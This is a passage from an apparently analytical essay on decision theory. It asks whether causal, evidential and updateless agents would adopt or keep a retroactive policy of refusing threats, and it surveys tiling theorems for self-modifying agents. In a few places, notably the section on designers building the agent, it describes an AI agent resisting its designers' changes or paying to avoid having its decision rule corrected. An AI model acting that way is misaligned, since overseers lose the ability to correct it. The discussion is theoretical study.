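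Another method is to give the agent a surrogate goal, a harmless new concern that it dislikes losing slightly more than what it actually values, so that threateners target the surrogate instead. According to DiGiovanni, this arguably works only if the agent adopts the goal before anybody makes other bargaining commitments. Adopting one after a threat has been made would therefore be too late to deflect that threat. If the agent also binds itself at that point to refuse all earlier threats unconditionally, it can no longer renegotiate, even with threateners that left room for it.

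## Would a causal agent ever adopt such a policy?

When a causal agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, it can choose any policy it likes. By default it becomes Son-of-CDT, which refuses threats that depend on the new code and pays on threats from before. It could also add a retroactive clause that tells it to refuse Monday's threats as well. But the agent judges the clause by its effects from Tuesday on, and those are normally only harmful.

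### What the clause is worth on Tuesday

Let n be the expected number of earlier threats that the agent will have to answer. Without the clause it pays 1 on each, and with the clause it loses 10 on each. Later threats make no difference to the comparison, because Son-of-CDT already refuses them. The clause therefore changes the agent's expected result by

−10n − (−n) = −9n.

With a 40% chance of a single threat, n is 0.4 and the agent expects to lose 3.6 from the clause. Nothing the agent writes on Tuesday can lower n, so the clause never produces a gain, and it avoids a loss only when n is 0.

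Soares and Fallenstein give the reasoning of such an agent in their Retro Blackmail problem, where a researcher predicts the agent from its original code. The agent considers what the researcher will find when working through that code:

- If the copy in the code would install the clause, the researcher makes no threat, and what the agent now writes doesn't matter.
- If the copy would not install it, the researcher deploys the virus, and the clause turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million.

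The agent regards the copy's choice as independent of its own, so it concludes that the clause can only hurt and rejects it. The copy reasons the same way and also rejects the clause, so the researcher strikes. The agent rejects the clause even if it can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains the original code.

An agent might reach the clause by thinking about commitments in general. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) imagines two firm believers in CDT who decide together to commit immediately to one-boxing. They then extend the commitment to every problem of the same kind, and end up with something close to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory without doubting CDT. Another commenter replies that this only turns them into Son-of-CDT, which still takes both boxes if the prediction was made before their conversation.

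Vladimir Nesov suggested in the same discussion that a CDT agent acts as though it doesn't care about events outside its causal future. More events fall outside that future as time passes, so the agent gradually loses part of its values. Becoming Son-of-CDT stops further loss but doesn't restore what the agent has already lost. On this view, the agent on Tuesday no longer cares about preventing Monday's threat and won't give up anything in the future to prevent it.

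### Installing the clause for its side effects

A causal agent could still want the clause because of its effect on people who haven't acted yet. The simplest case is a bribe. Carlsmith remarks that if somebody will give you millions for believing that Paris is in Ohio, it may be worth making yourself believe it. Similarly, a CDT agent that expects to lose 3.6 from the clause will install it for a fee of 4. It will also install the clause if it would lose more than 3.6 by exempting Monday's threats, for example because it would have to investigate when each threatener committed and which code they used.

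A causal agent could also adopt such a policy for deterrence. Suppose somebody commits to a threat on Friday, after reading the new code, and forges evidence that they committed on Monday. Son-of-CDT can't detect the forgery, so it pays 1. An agent that refuses everybody gives the forger no reason to try.

The agent's reputation matters too. If threateners who can't read its code see it pay on Wednesday, they won't know that it pays only people who committed before the reform, so they will threaten it as well.

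Let m be the expected number of later threats that the clause would prevent in these ways. The clause saves m and costs 9n, so a causal agent installs it when

m > 9n.

At n = 0.4, the clause has to prevent more than 3.6 later threats. For a threatened loss L and a demand d, resisting n earlier threats is justified if the clause prevents m later ones, where m > n × (L/d − 1). With the $150 million virus and the $100 million demand, preventing one later threat justifies resisting almost two earlier ones. With a loss of 100 and a demand of 1, the clause has to prevent more than 99 later threats to justify resisting one earlier threat.

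The condition is hard to meet because m depends on threateners knowing a certain amount and no more. Threateners who can read the code and can't fake a date already leave Son-of-CDT alone, and the clause won't deter those who know nothing about the agent. It helps only against threateners who can recognise an agent that refuses everybody but either can't recognise an agent that makes an exception or can exploit one.

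If a causal agent can pay some of Monday's threateners in secret, it will also prefer a policy of refusing only where others are watching. Suppose it expects two such threats, one public and one secret, and thinks that a public refusal would prevent 12 later threats. Refusing only the public one gains 12 − 9 = 3, while refusing both loses 18 to gain 12. The agent therefore writes a clause that covers only public demands. It never counts Monday's threats among those it can prevent, so it isn't judging its policy from Sunday's standpoint.

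### Could the agent be inside the threatener's prediction?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the researcher Andrew Critch have suggested that a causal agent might get the benefits of one-boxing because it could be a simulation that the predictor is running. Carlsmith gives an example in which the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation, cares only about what the real agent receives, and is 99% confident that both versions will take one box. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. One-boxing has an expected value of $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505, so a CDT agent takes one box.

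The same reasoning applies to Monday's threatener, if they predicted the agent by simulating its reform on Tuesday and its response on Wednesday. An agent that is rewriting itself might be in that simulation, in which case the threatener hasn't yet decided whether to commit. Suppose that the agent expects its real counterpart to pay. The clause then has these effects:

- In the simulation, it causes the threatener to leave the real agent alone, which saves 1.
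- In reality, with the threat already made, it costs 9.

Suppose the agent has credence s that it is the simulation and credence 1 − s that it is real and under threat. The clause's expected gain is then s − 9(1 − s) = 10s − 9, which is positive when s is above 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, a credence of about one in a thousand is enough.

A credence above 0.9 is hard to justify. If the threatener runs one simulation and the agent can't tell which version it is, s is about 1/2. With ten simulations, s is 10/11, or about 0.91. That is enough if the threatener would drop the plan when any one of the ten refused. But if the threatener relies on one of the ten, picked at random, the agent has only a 1/11 chance of being that one. This equals its chance of being real, so the clause loses 9 as often as it saves 1.

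The calculation changes for an agent that expects its real counterpart to refuse. If it is the simulation and writes "pay", the threatener commits, the real agent refuses, and the loss is 10. The clause now saves 10 in the simulation, so it is worth installing when 10s > 9(1 − s), or when s is above 9/19, about 0.47. At s = 1/2, an agent therefore has reason to pay or refuse according to which it already expects to do. Simulation uncertainty can support a refusal that the agent already expects, but can't move an ordinary CDT agent away from paying unless s is much higher.

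Carlsmith doubts that this kind of uncertainty rescues CDT. The argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real one. If it cares only about itself, and the predictor will shut it down after it chooses, the result doesn't matter to it. The agent then has reason to consider only the real case, so it pays. A trading program that wants a particular fund to grow, whoever manages it, might have the right sort of goal. But Carlsmith points out that the different answer then comes from the agent's preferences, and CDT's answer doesn't change for agents with other preferences.

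The argument also works only if the predictor uses a simulation that the agent might be in. A predictor might instead study genes or watch many similar agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between near-identical copies, one may wear a blue hat and the other a red one, so each knows which it is. Carlsmith thinks they should still cooperate, and uncertainty about identity can't explain why. The same problem can arise in the threat game. If the threatener simulated only the unreformed agent, the simulation stopped before Tuesday, so an agent in the middle of its reform knows it isn't in that simulation.

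### Does an evidential agent do better?

An evidential agent that reforms on Tuesday, before it learns of any threat, counts its choice of code as evidence about Monday's prediction. It therefore installs the clause if it thinks more than nine in ten of Monday's threateners would have foreseen this and held back. A causal agent never installs the clause because of Monday's threats alone.

An evidential (EDT) agent wouldn't necessarily turn itself into an updateless one. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that it would instead become "son-of-EDT", an agent that tries to benefit those its parent was correlated with at the time of the change, but doesn't cooperate on the basis of new correlations of its own.

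In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor. The successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10, without seeing what the other does. Alice can deploy a program that always keeps its money, or an updateless program that cooperates if cooperation looks best by her prior. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy the updateless kind, and that two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do.

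The updateless program would pay, since it expects −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 from cooperating and about 0 from keeping its money. Alice's own choice isn't correlated with what Bob's successor does, so it will send her $10 with probability 0.5 whatever she deploys. She expects 5 from the program that keeps its money and 4 from the updateless one, so she deploys the one that keeps its money.

A similar split could arise with threats. Suppose the agent can install a standard updateless program that thousands of other agents already run, and Monday's threatener learned how to deal with the program by watching those agents. Once installed, the program would correlate with what the threatener saw. But the evidential parent may think its decision to install the program is no evidence about what the threatener saw, in which case it will write "pay" for that threatener. It will write "refuse" for a threatener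 who modelled the parent and foresaw its choice. Son-of-EDT therefore also has a cutoff, which depends on what the parent's choice is evidence about, whereas Son-of-CDT's cutoff depends on what the choice causes.

Finnveden's argument covers only agents that don't observe or predict each other, and he expects further complications if they do. In the example, deploying the updateless program would be much better if Alice and Bob could see each other's choices. Threats always involve some prediction, so his result is only a guide to how son-of-EDT would treat them.

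He also argues that the successor will want to find out whom its parent was correlated with, and will change whom it helps as it learns more. In the case of a threat, it might investigate whether the threatener had really modelled the parent. But the parent wouldn't want it to take the parent's actual choice into account when estimating these correlations. Once the choice is known, it no longer varies, so its correlation with anything would appear to be zero.

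### Persuading the agent that CDT is wrong

So far the agent has judged the clause by its own standard. But it might come to reject that standard, and it could then install the clause even when m is 0 and it is certain it isn't a simulation.

Carlsmith's main argument against CDT is meant to produce this change of mind. It uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies of a deterministic AI system, which receive the same inputs and each want money only for themselves. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. A CDT agent that thinks there is a 1% chance that its copy will send the money values taking the $1,000 at $11,000 and sending the money at $10,000, so it takes the $1,000. But the copies can't act differently, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. Carlsmith asks why an agent should compare its options using amounts it shouldn't expect to get.

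Arbital makes the same criticism of CDT in Newcomb's problem. If two thirds of people take one box, an agent that hasn't yet settled its choice may value two-boxing at about $667,667, although an accurate predictor will leave it with $1,000. Similarly, on Tuesday, a CDT agent that sees a 40% chance of a threat values the clause at −4, although agents that install the clause lose nothing if everybody who could have threatened them is a perfect forecaster. A defender of CDT can reply that these figures are estimates of what would happen if the act changed and everything outside its influence stayed the same, not forecasts.

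Many philosophers find that reply sufficient. Carlsmith cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31% favoured two-boxing, 21% favoured one-boxing and 47% gave another answer. Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and published his report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory has struggled to win over academic philosophers. So a causal agent that consulted the experts would not find them united against CDT.

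Persuading the agent to adopt EDT is also not enough. If the twin case convinces it to switch on Wednesday, after the demand has arrived, it still pays, because it knows that the threat exists. To refuse, it must accept the separate claim that it should follow the policy that was best from an earlier standpoint. DiGiovanni rejects this claim in *Against dynamic consistency*. In Newcomb's problem, the earlier self wins if the predictor expects the later self to take one box, but the later self gains nothing by actually doing so. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to measure winning from any perspective other than the choosing agent's.

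Someone might object that rational agents carry out their intentions. DiGiovanni answers that in most cases, either the agent has learned nothing relevant since it formed the intention, so it still has the same reasons, or the intention already determines what it will do, so it has no decision left to make. Neither is true of Monday's threat, because the agent has learned of the threat since Sunday and formed no intention on Sunday that binds it now.

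Finally, the agent must be open to persuasion. A human who accepts CDT holds it as an opinion, which may change. A program that simply calculates causal expected values may understand every argument against CDT, and even agree that other agents end up richer, and still choose the same way. To be persuaded, it would need to treat its decision rule as something it could be wrong about. A strict CDT agent that foresees being persuaded would treat the argument like any other harmful modification. At n = 0.4, it would pay up to 3.6 to avoid hearing the argument, provided that being persuaded would have no other effects.

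### Building the agent differently

Designers could avoid the problem by never giving the agent CDT, or by changing its code themselves. They can do this even if they use CDT themselves, as long as they act early enough. As Soares and Fallenstein note, a causal reasoner pays when blackmailed but prefers to build agents that refuse. On Sunday, causal designers who expect accurate threateners will program the agent to refuse.

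For these designers the refusal isn't retroactive, because they choose it before anyone has copied the code. The cutoff has moved back to the moment of design. If the threatener made the prediction before then, by studying the designers, causal designers will treat it as fixed and write "pay".

Designers who act on Tuesday face the same calculation as the agent. If they care only about the losses that their change causes, a patch that adds the clause loses them 9n and they have no reason to install it. They may have more reason than the agent to care about deterrence, since a company that sells a thousand agents would benefit whenever the patch prevented a later threat against any of them. Otherwise they need a reason that doesn't depend on the effects of the patch, such as a belief that agents ought to follow the policy that was best on Sunday.

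They would also need control over the agent. A CDT agent values keeping the clause out at 9n, so it may try to stop them. According to Demski and colleagues, designers who want an advanced AI system to keep a safety property must ensure it has no motive to remove that property by editing itself or manipulating people. Installing the clause before the agent can do either would be easier than adding it afterwards.

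If the designers train the agent by rewarding good results, the training scenarios determine which policy it learns. If every scenario begins after a demand has arrived, paying scores −1 and refusing scores −10, so the agent learns to pay. If every scenario begins earlier, with an accurate threatener examining the current version of the agent, refusing scores 0 and paying scores −1, so the agent learns to refuse. To teach the retroactive clause, the designers would need scenarios in which the threatener examined an older version. Refusal would then score better on average only if more than 90% of those threateners foresaw how training would change the agent and held back if they expected refusal.

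Carlsmith describes something similar for humans. Suppose you play Newcomb's problem with toy money as often as you like, and the opaque box is full whenever you take it alone and empty whenever you take both boxes. By the time you play for real money, you would feel that your choice settles what is in the opaque box. He says this intuition is strongest when the predictor can anticipate even arbitrary or whimsical choices. A threatener who had only an old copy of the agent would find such choices difficult to predict.

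A designer who prefers to write the decision rule directly must specify it exactly. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it isn't enough to give an agent the right preferences and let it improve its own reasoning, because how it evaluates hypothetical choices also determines what it tries to achieve. They show that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies still pays in Retro Blackmail. The agent they want would reason that the copy in its original code will reach the same conclusion it does, so if it installs the clause, the copy will too, and nobody will threaten it. To build such an agent, designers need a general account of what would be true if a given program produced a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory one existed.

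## Would an agent that adopted such a policy keep it?

Suppose the designers install the retroactive clause, and the agent can still edit its own code. On Wednesday, having received Monday's demand, it loses 10 if it refuses and 1 if it pays. If the part of the program that approves edits still judges them by their causal effects, the agent deletes the clause and pays. A threatener who foresaw this on Monday had no reason not to make the demand.

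Let k be the threatener's estimate of the chance that the agent keeps the clause until the demand arrives. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the agent pays and loses c if it carries out the threat. Its expected gain from committing is (1 − k) − ck, so it commits when k is below 1/(1 + c). If c = 4, the clause deters the threatener whenever k exceeds 0.2, even if the threatener thinks the agent will probably drop it. If c = 0.1, k has to exceed about 0.91.

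Demski and colleagues mention nuclear deterrence as a case where this kind of credibility matters. A promise to retaliate prevents an attack only if the attacker believes it, but once the attack had happened, a CDT or EDT agent would advise against retaliation that made things worse.

### Why UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself

A decision procedure tiles if an agent that uses it doesn't want to replace it with a different one. Early research on tiling was about agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system can prove it, so such an agent has trouble approving a successor that relies on proofs in the same system. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport used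 this fact in 2025 to prove tiling theorems for updateless agents.

In their model, a policy assigns an act to each observation, and some acts are edits that fix what the agent will do at other observations. Every edit has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. To find the effective policy, you replace each edit with its imitation and change the policy to include the responses the edit would have forced, repeating until no edits are left. For example, suppose an agent's policy is to pay on Wednesday, but also to edit its code on Tuesday so that it will refuse. Its effective policy is to pretend to edit on Tuesday and refuse on Wednesday.

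The theorem for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses whole policies, needs an assumption called policy fairness. In symbols,

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂),

where eff(π) is the effective policy of π and E is the expected utility by the agent's prior. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, because an agent can walk another way. A world that punishes agents for being written in C++ is unfair. The proof is short:

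1. Take any policy π that contains an edit, and work out eff(π).
2. Since eff(π) contains no edits, its own effective policy is eff(π) again.
3. The two policies have the same effective policy, so by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every policy that edits the agent is therefore matched by an equally good one that doesn't, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to edit itself.

The agent may still be indifferent, but even a tiny cost of editing would then decide the matter against it.

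Policy fairness can fail when someone examines only an agent's original code. Suppose a builder creates only agents that will pay threateners, but checks just their original code and doesn't foresee edits. An agent whose original code refuses to pay never exists. An agent that starts as a payer can edit itself to refuse before a threatener inspects it, and so gets the full value of existing. The two have the same effective policy if the original refuser pretends to make the edit, yet an agent judging from before its creation strictly prefers to be the one that edits.

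### An agent that decides one response at a time

Demski and colleagues find their first theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in a single calculation, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. Realistic agents do new thinking when a situation arises, so Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do.

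UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it chooses each response separately. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the earlier choice between $10 and $20, and then it wants to edit itself. In one of the paper's examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the press, and is told to press again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If the agent thinks at the first press that there is an 80% chance its second press will be red, pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, and pressing green 0.2 × $10 = $2. If it can press green and edit its code to press green again, it gets $10, so it prefers the edit.

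The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming policy coordination, which requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good as the agent's own response when considered alone. The button case violates this, because two greens beat two reds but a single green looks worse than a single red. Under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an edit. If it did, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall, so the harmless act in that version would have to look at least as good as the edit, contradicting the strict preference. The paper criticises this result because the agent trusts itself only because of the bold assumption that its decisions are good.

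The third theorem gives the agent an argument it could follow itself. It assumes that each edit changes exactly one response, can't change its own, and can't force further edits. The argument then goes as follows for an edit on Tuesday that forces the agent to refuse on Wednesday:

1. The edit is worth as much as pretending to edit, combined with the news that the agent would refuse on Wednesday anyway. This is called fine-grained fairness.
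2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of acts for the two days.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary act on Tuesday combined with the news that on Wednesday the agent will choose by its own rule. This step needs two assumptions. "Faith in joint argmax" means that the agent expects the abstract instruction "do whatever comes out best" to be at least as good as the best act it could name. "Action coordination" means that it is certain that the best Wednesday act, judged alone, is also best alongside a good Tuesday act.
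4. The agent already knows that it chooses by its own rule, so this is no news. The edit is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary act on Tuesday.

The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't have to know which act it will choose on Wednesday. But the agent needs faith in joint argmax, which resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. It also has to reason about its own probabilities, which leads to problems of self-reference. The limits on edits are severe too, and Demski and colleagues expect some limit to remain in any theorem about agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of changing itself permanently. They present all three theorems as mathematical sketches.

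### Later work on tiling

In the first paper, edits form a separate class of acts that always work. Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this assumption. He explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) that the agent now assigns every act some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a program can damage itself by opening a file as well as by rewriting its code. He calls the improvement incremental.

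An unsigned web note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the chess-move assumption. Its first result is that if the agent's estimate of its own best response is too low by at most ε, an edit can look better than the best ordinary act by at most ε. With ε = 0.3, the agent might accept an edit that seems to save 0.3, but not one that seems to save more. The note then uses a learning agent whose average error shrinks towards zero. The version with the fewest assumptions about the environment requires the agent to try every combination of acts infinitely often, though more and more rarely. This doesn't help much with Monday's threat, which arrives once.

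Demski was still looking for his next theorem when he wrote *Coherent Care* (2026), which rejects the peaceful division between acts and policies. According to *Abram Demski*, his page on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, his project there models trust between agents that update. It uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

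### When the prior or the standpoint changes

All three 2025 theorems use a single prior, so the agent that considers an edit on Tuesday and the agent that acts on Wednesday use the same probabilities. An open-minded agent's prior can change between the two days. Suppose that on Tuesday its prior puts the chance of a threat at 0.4 if it would pay and 0.01 if it would refuse, so paying loses 0.4 on average and refusing loses 0.1. It foresees that by Wednesday it will have rebuilt its prior and raised the chance of a threat if it would refuse to 0.05. Refusing would then lose 0.5 on average, so it would pay. By Tuesday's prior, switching to paying loses 0.3, so the agent would give up as much as 0.3 to block the change, unless it expects the rebuilt prior to be more accurate.

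The same problem arises if the agent moves its standpoint forward over time, as it does under Eventual Learning, Demski's condition that an agent must sooner or later take each piece of evidence into account. Judged by its earlier beliefs, the agent would do better to freeze its standpoint and so outlast a patient threatener. *Coherent Care* suggests a way to represent agents whose prior changes. Each stage of the agent could have its own prior in addition to its updated beliefs, which would give a form of open-minded updatelessness. Demski wants this for cases where an agent's concepts change, but he hasn't yet proved a tiling theorem for it.

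Tiling doesn't favour refusal either. The proof for UDT 1.1 works for any prior that satisfies policy fairness, including one on which Monday's threats don't depend on the agent's policy. An agent with that prior pays Monday's threatener and never wants to change. Son-of-CDT is also stable, since it never moves its dividing line between old and new commitments. The theorems can reassure someone who has already built an agent that refuses Monday's threats, but they give no reason to build one.

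### Would an updateless agent choose a copy of itself?

Finnveden doubts that an updateless evidential agent tiles. He thinks his argument about the successors of ordinary evidential agents applies to updateless ones too. Choosing a successor today and acting as that successor tomorrow are different decisions, and even under the same prior, tomorrow's decision may be correlated with things that today's is not. Today's agent won't want its successor to give anything up for the sake of those extra correlations.

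Suppose again that the threatener has watched thousands of mature copies of the agent's program. The mature successor treats its own refusal as good evidence that the threatener expected refusal. It puts the chance of a threat at 0.02 if it refuses and 0.4 if it pays, so it refuses, expecting to lose 0.2 rather than 0.4. Today's agent sees no such link between its own edit and what the threatener observed. It expects the other copies to refuse and puts the chance of a threat at 0.02 whatever it does. It expects to lose 0.2 if it leaves the successor alone and only 0.02 if it edits the successor to pay, so it makes the edit.

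Demski replied that every tiling result depends on assumptions, and that the one needed here is in the spirit of the theory, namely that an edit that forces an act should have the same correlations as the later decision to perform that act. He sees the two as differing only in how the agent computes its policy, which a fair environment ignores. Fine-grained fairness is an assumption of this sort.

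Finnveden agreed that this would probably defeat his counterexample, but he considers it a big assumption and wouldn't generally rely on it in practice. He asked whether a human's decision to program a young AI to take some action has the same correlations as a superintelligence's decision a thousand years later. Intuitively, the human's choice would correlate mostly with the choices of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. Demski thinks UDT may need generalising. He would count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without the assumption but still chose its successor sensibly.

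The threat example supports Finnveden. A threatener could realistically study a popular program, and what it saw would have no connection to one owner's decision to edit one copy.

Demski sees another source of instability in a prior that covers a very wide range of possible worlds. He thinks an agent with such a prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance, because if people can see that UDT has trouble learning, so can a rational agent. This is compatible with the theorem for UDT 1.1, which assumes policy fairness, a condition that a broad prior is likely to violate. For example, if the inhabitants of Lizard World rewarded any agent that rewrote itself, a large enough reward would lead the agent to do so.

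### When an open-minded agent closes its mind

Macé and colleagues define open-minded updatelessness only up to a given point in an agent's history, so an agent that satisfies the definition today may abandon open-mindedness tomorrow. They think an open-minded agent would want to commit to a known policy, and stop revising it, only if staying open-minded takes more computation, might lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or would make others respond to it differently than to an agent with a fixed policy.

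Alice's game of Chicken can illustrate them if we give her beliefs about what she will later think of, which Macé and colleagues' framework doesn't include. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she will come to give the crazy predictor a prior probability of 0.2, and otherwise she expects to dismiss it. She also believes that whichever estimate she reaches will be right. If she stays open-minded, she swerves when dared in the first case and loses 1, and she loses nothing in the second, so her average loss is 0.25. If she commits now to always daring, she loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 on average in the first case and nothing in the second, so her average loss is 0.5. She therefore stays open-minded.

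Each condition can reverse this:

- If revising her policy would take computation worth more than 0.25 to her, she closes her mind.
- Suppose she thinks that the estimate of 0.2 would be a mistake, perhaps because a clever opponent had talked her into it, and that the right figure would be 0.01. Committing to dare now loses 0.25 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.025, so she commits.
- Suppose predictors can simulate a fixed policy easily but an open-minded one only with difficulty, and a fraction x of the normal ones guess that she will swerve, and dare. In the three cases out of four where she would not swerve, this adds 7.5x to her loss. Committing is better once x exceeds 1/30.

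The third condition is the most likely to hold for an agent that expects threats, because a threatener may find a fixed refusal easier to believe than one the agent could revise. But by fixing its refusal, the agent gives up the chance to correct its response to Monday's threats.

### Does rationality require sticking to a plan?

An agent is dynamically consistent if it never later wants to depart from the plan it judged best earlier. Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents must be dynamically consistent, and about what an agent should do if it isn't. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan it can expect to carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out because it made that choice, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else when the time comes.

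Suppose that on Sunday an agent has a 40% chance of being threatened later if it would pay, and no chance if it would refuse, because the threatener predicts accurately which it would do. Paying would lose the agent 1, and for 0.3 it can buy a lock that will force it to refuse. A sophisticated agent that expects to give in on Wednesday buys the lock, because without it the agent would lose 0.4 on average. A resolute agent decides to refuse and loses nothing, provided that the threatener can tell that it is resolute. Retroactive updatelessness goes further than resolute choice, since the agent follows a plan that it never made but would have made.

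An agent's capacity for resolve may depend on its record. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Ainslie's idea that willpower is a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves, enforced by the person's predictions about their own behavior. Someone who has resisted temptation before can expect to resist again, while someone who has usually given in expects to give in, hedges against it and makes no commitment. An agent that has always paid could get stuck in the same way, buying locks on Sunday because it doesn't expect itself to refuse.

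Demski and colleagues treat stability as a possible test of rationality, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. They note that the test is rather strict and that CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein find that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons. Causal decision theorists who accept inconsistency over time reject the test, as does DiGiovanni.

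Some people are drawn to resolute choice without accepting EDT. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. Many appealed to the benefits of committing to one box, and agreed after discussion that this reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. The intuition is therefore common, but causal decision theorists can explain it as a confusion between a good commitment and a good act.

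Demski's principle that an agent's decisions shouldn't work against each other is a weaker requirement, which updating agents could also accept. In *Coherent Care* he suggests testing for such conflict by asking whether there is another way of deciding that every stage of the agent would prefer. Suppose the agent buys the lock on Sunday, then on Wednesday pays 5 to break it and 1 to the threatener. Its expected loss on Sunday is 0.3 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.7, compared with 0.4 if it simply pays the threatener without buying a lock. On Wednesday, too, it would rather lose 1 than 6, so both stages would be better off if it had never bought the lock.

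However, the test doesn't determine whether the agent should pay or refuse. On Sunday the agent prefers to refuse, because it loses 0 instead of 0.4, but on Wednesday it prefers to pay, because it loses 1 instead of 10. Demski suggests that the answer may depend on whether the agent is certain of its values. If it is, it should be updateless. But an agent that cares only about the real world also learns what to care about when it finds out which world is real, so it can pay on Wednesday without conflict between its Sunday and Wednesday selves. He hasn't worked out the details.
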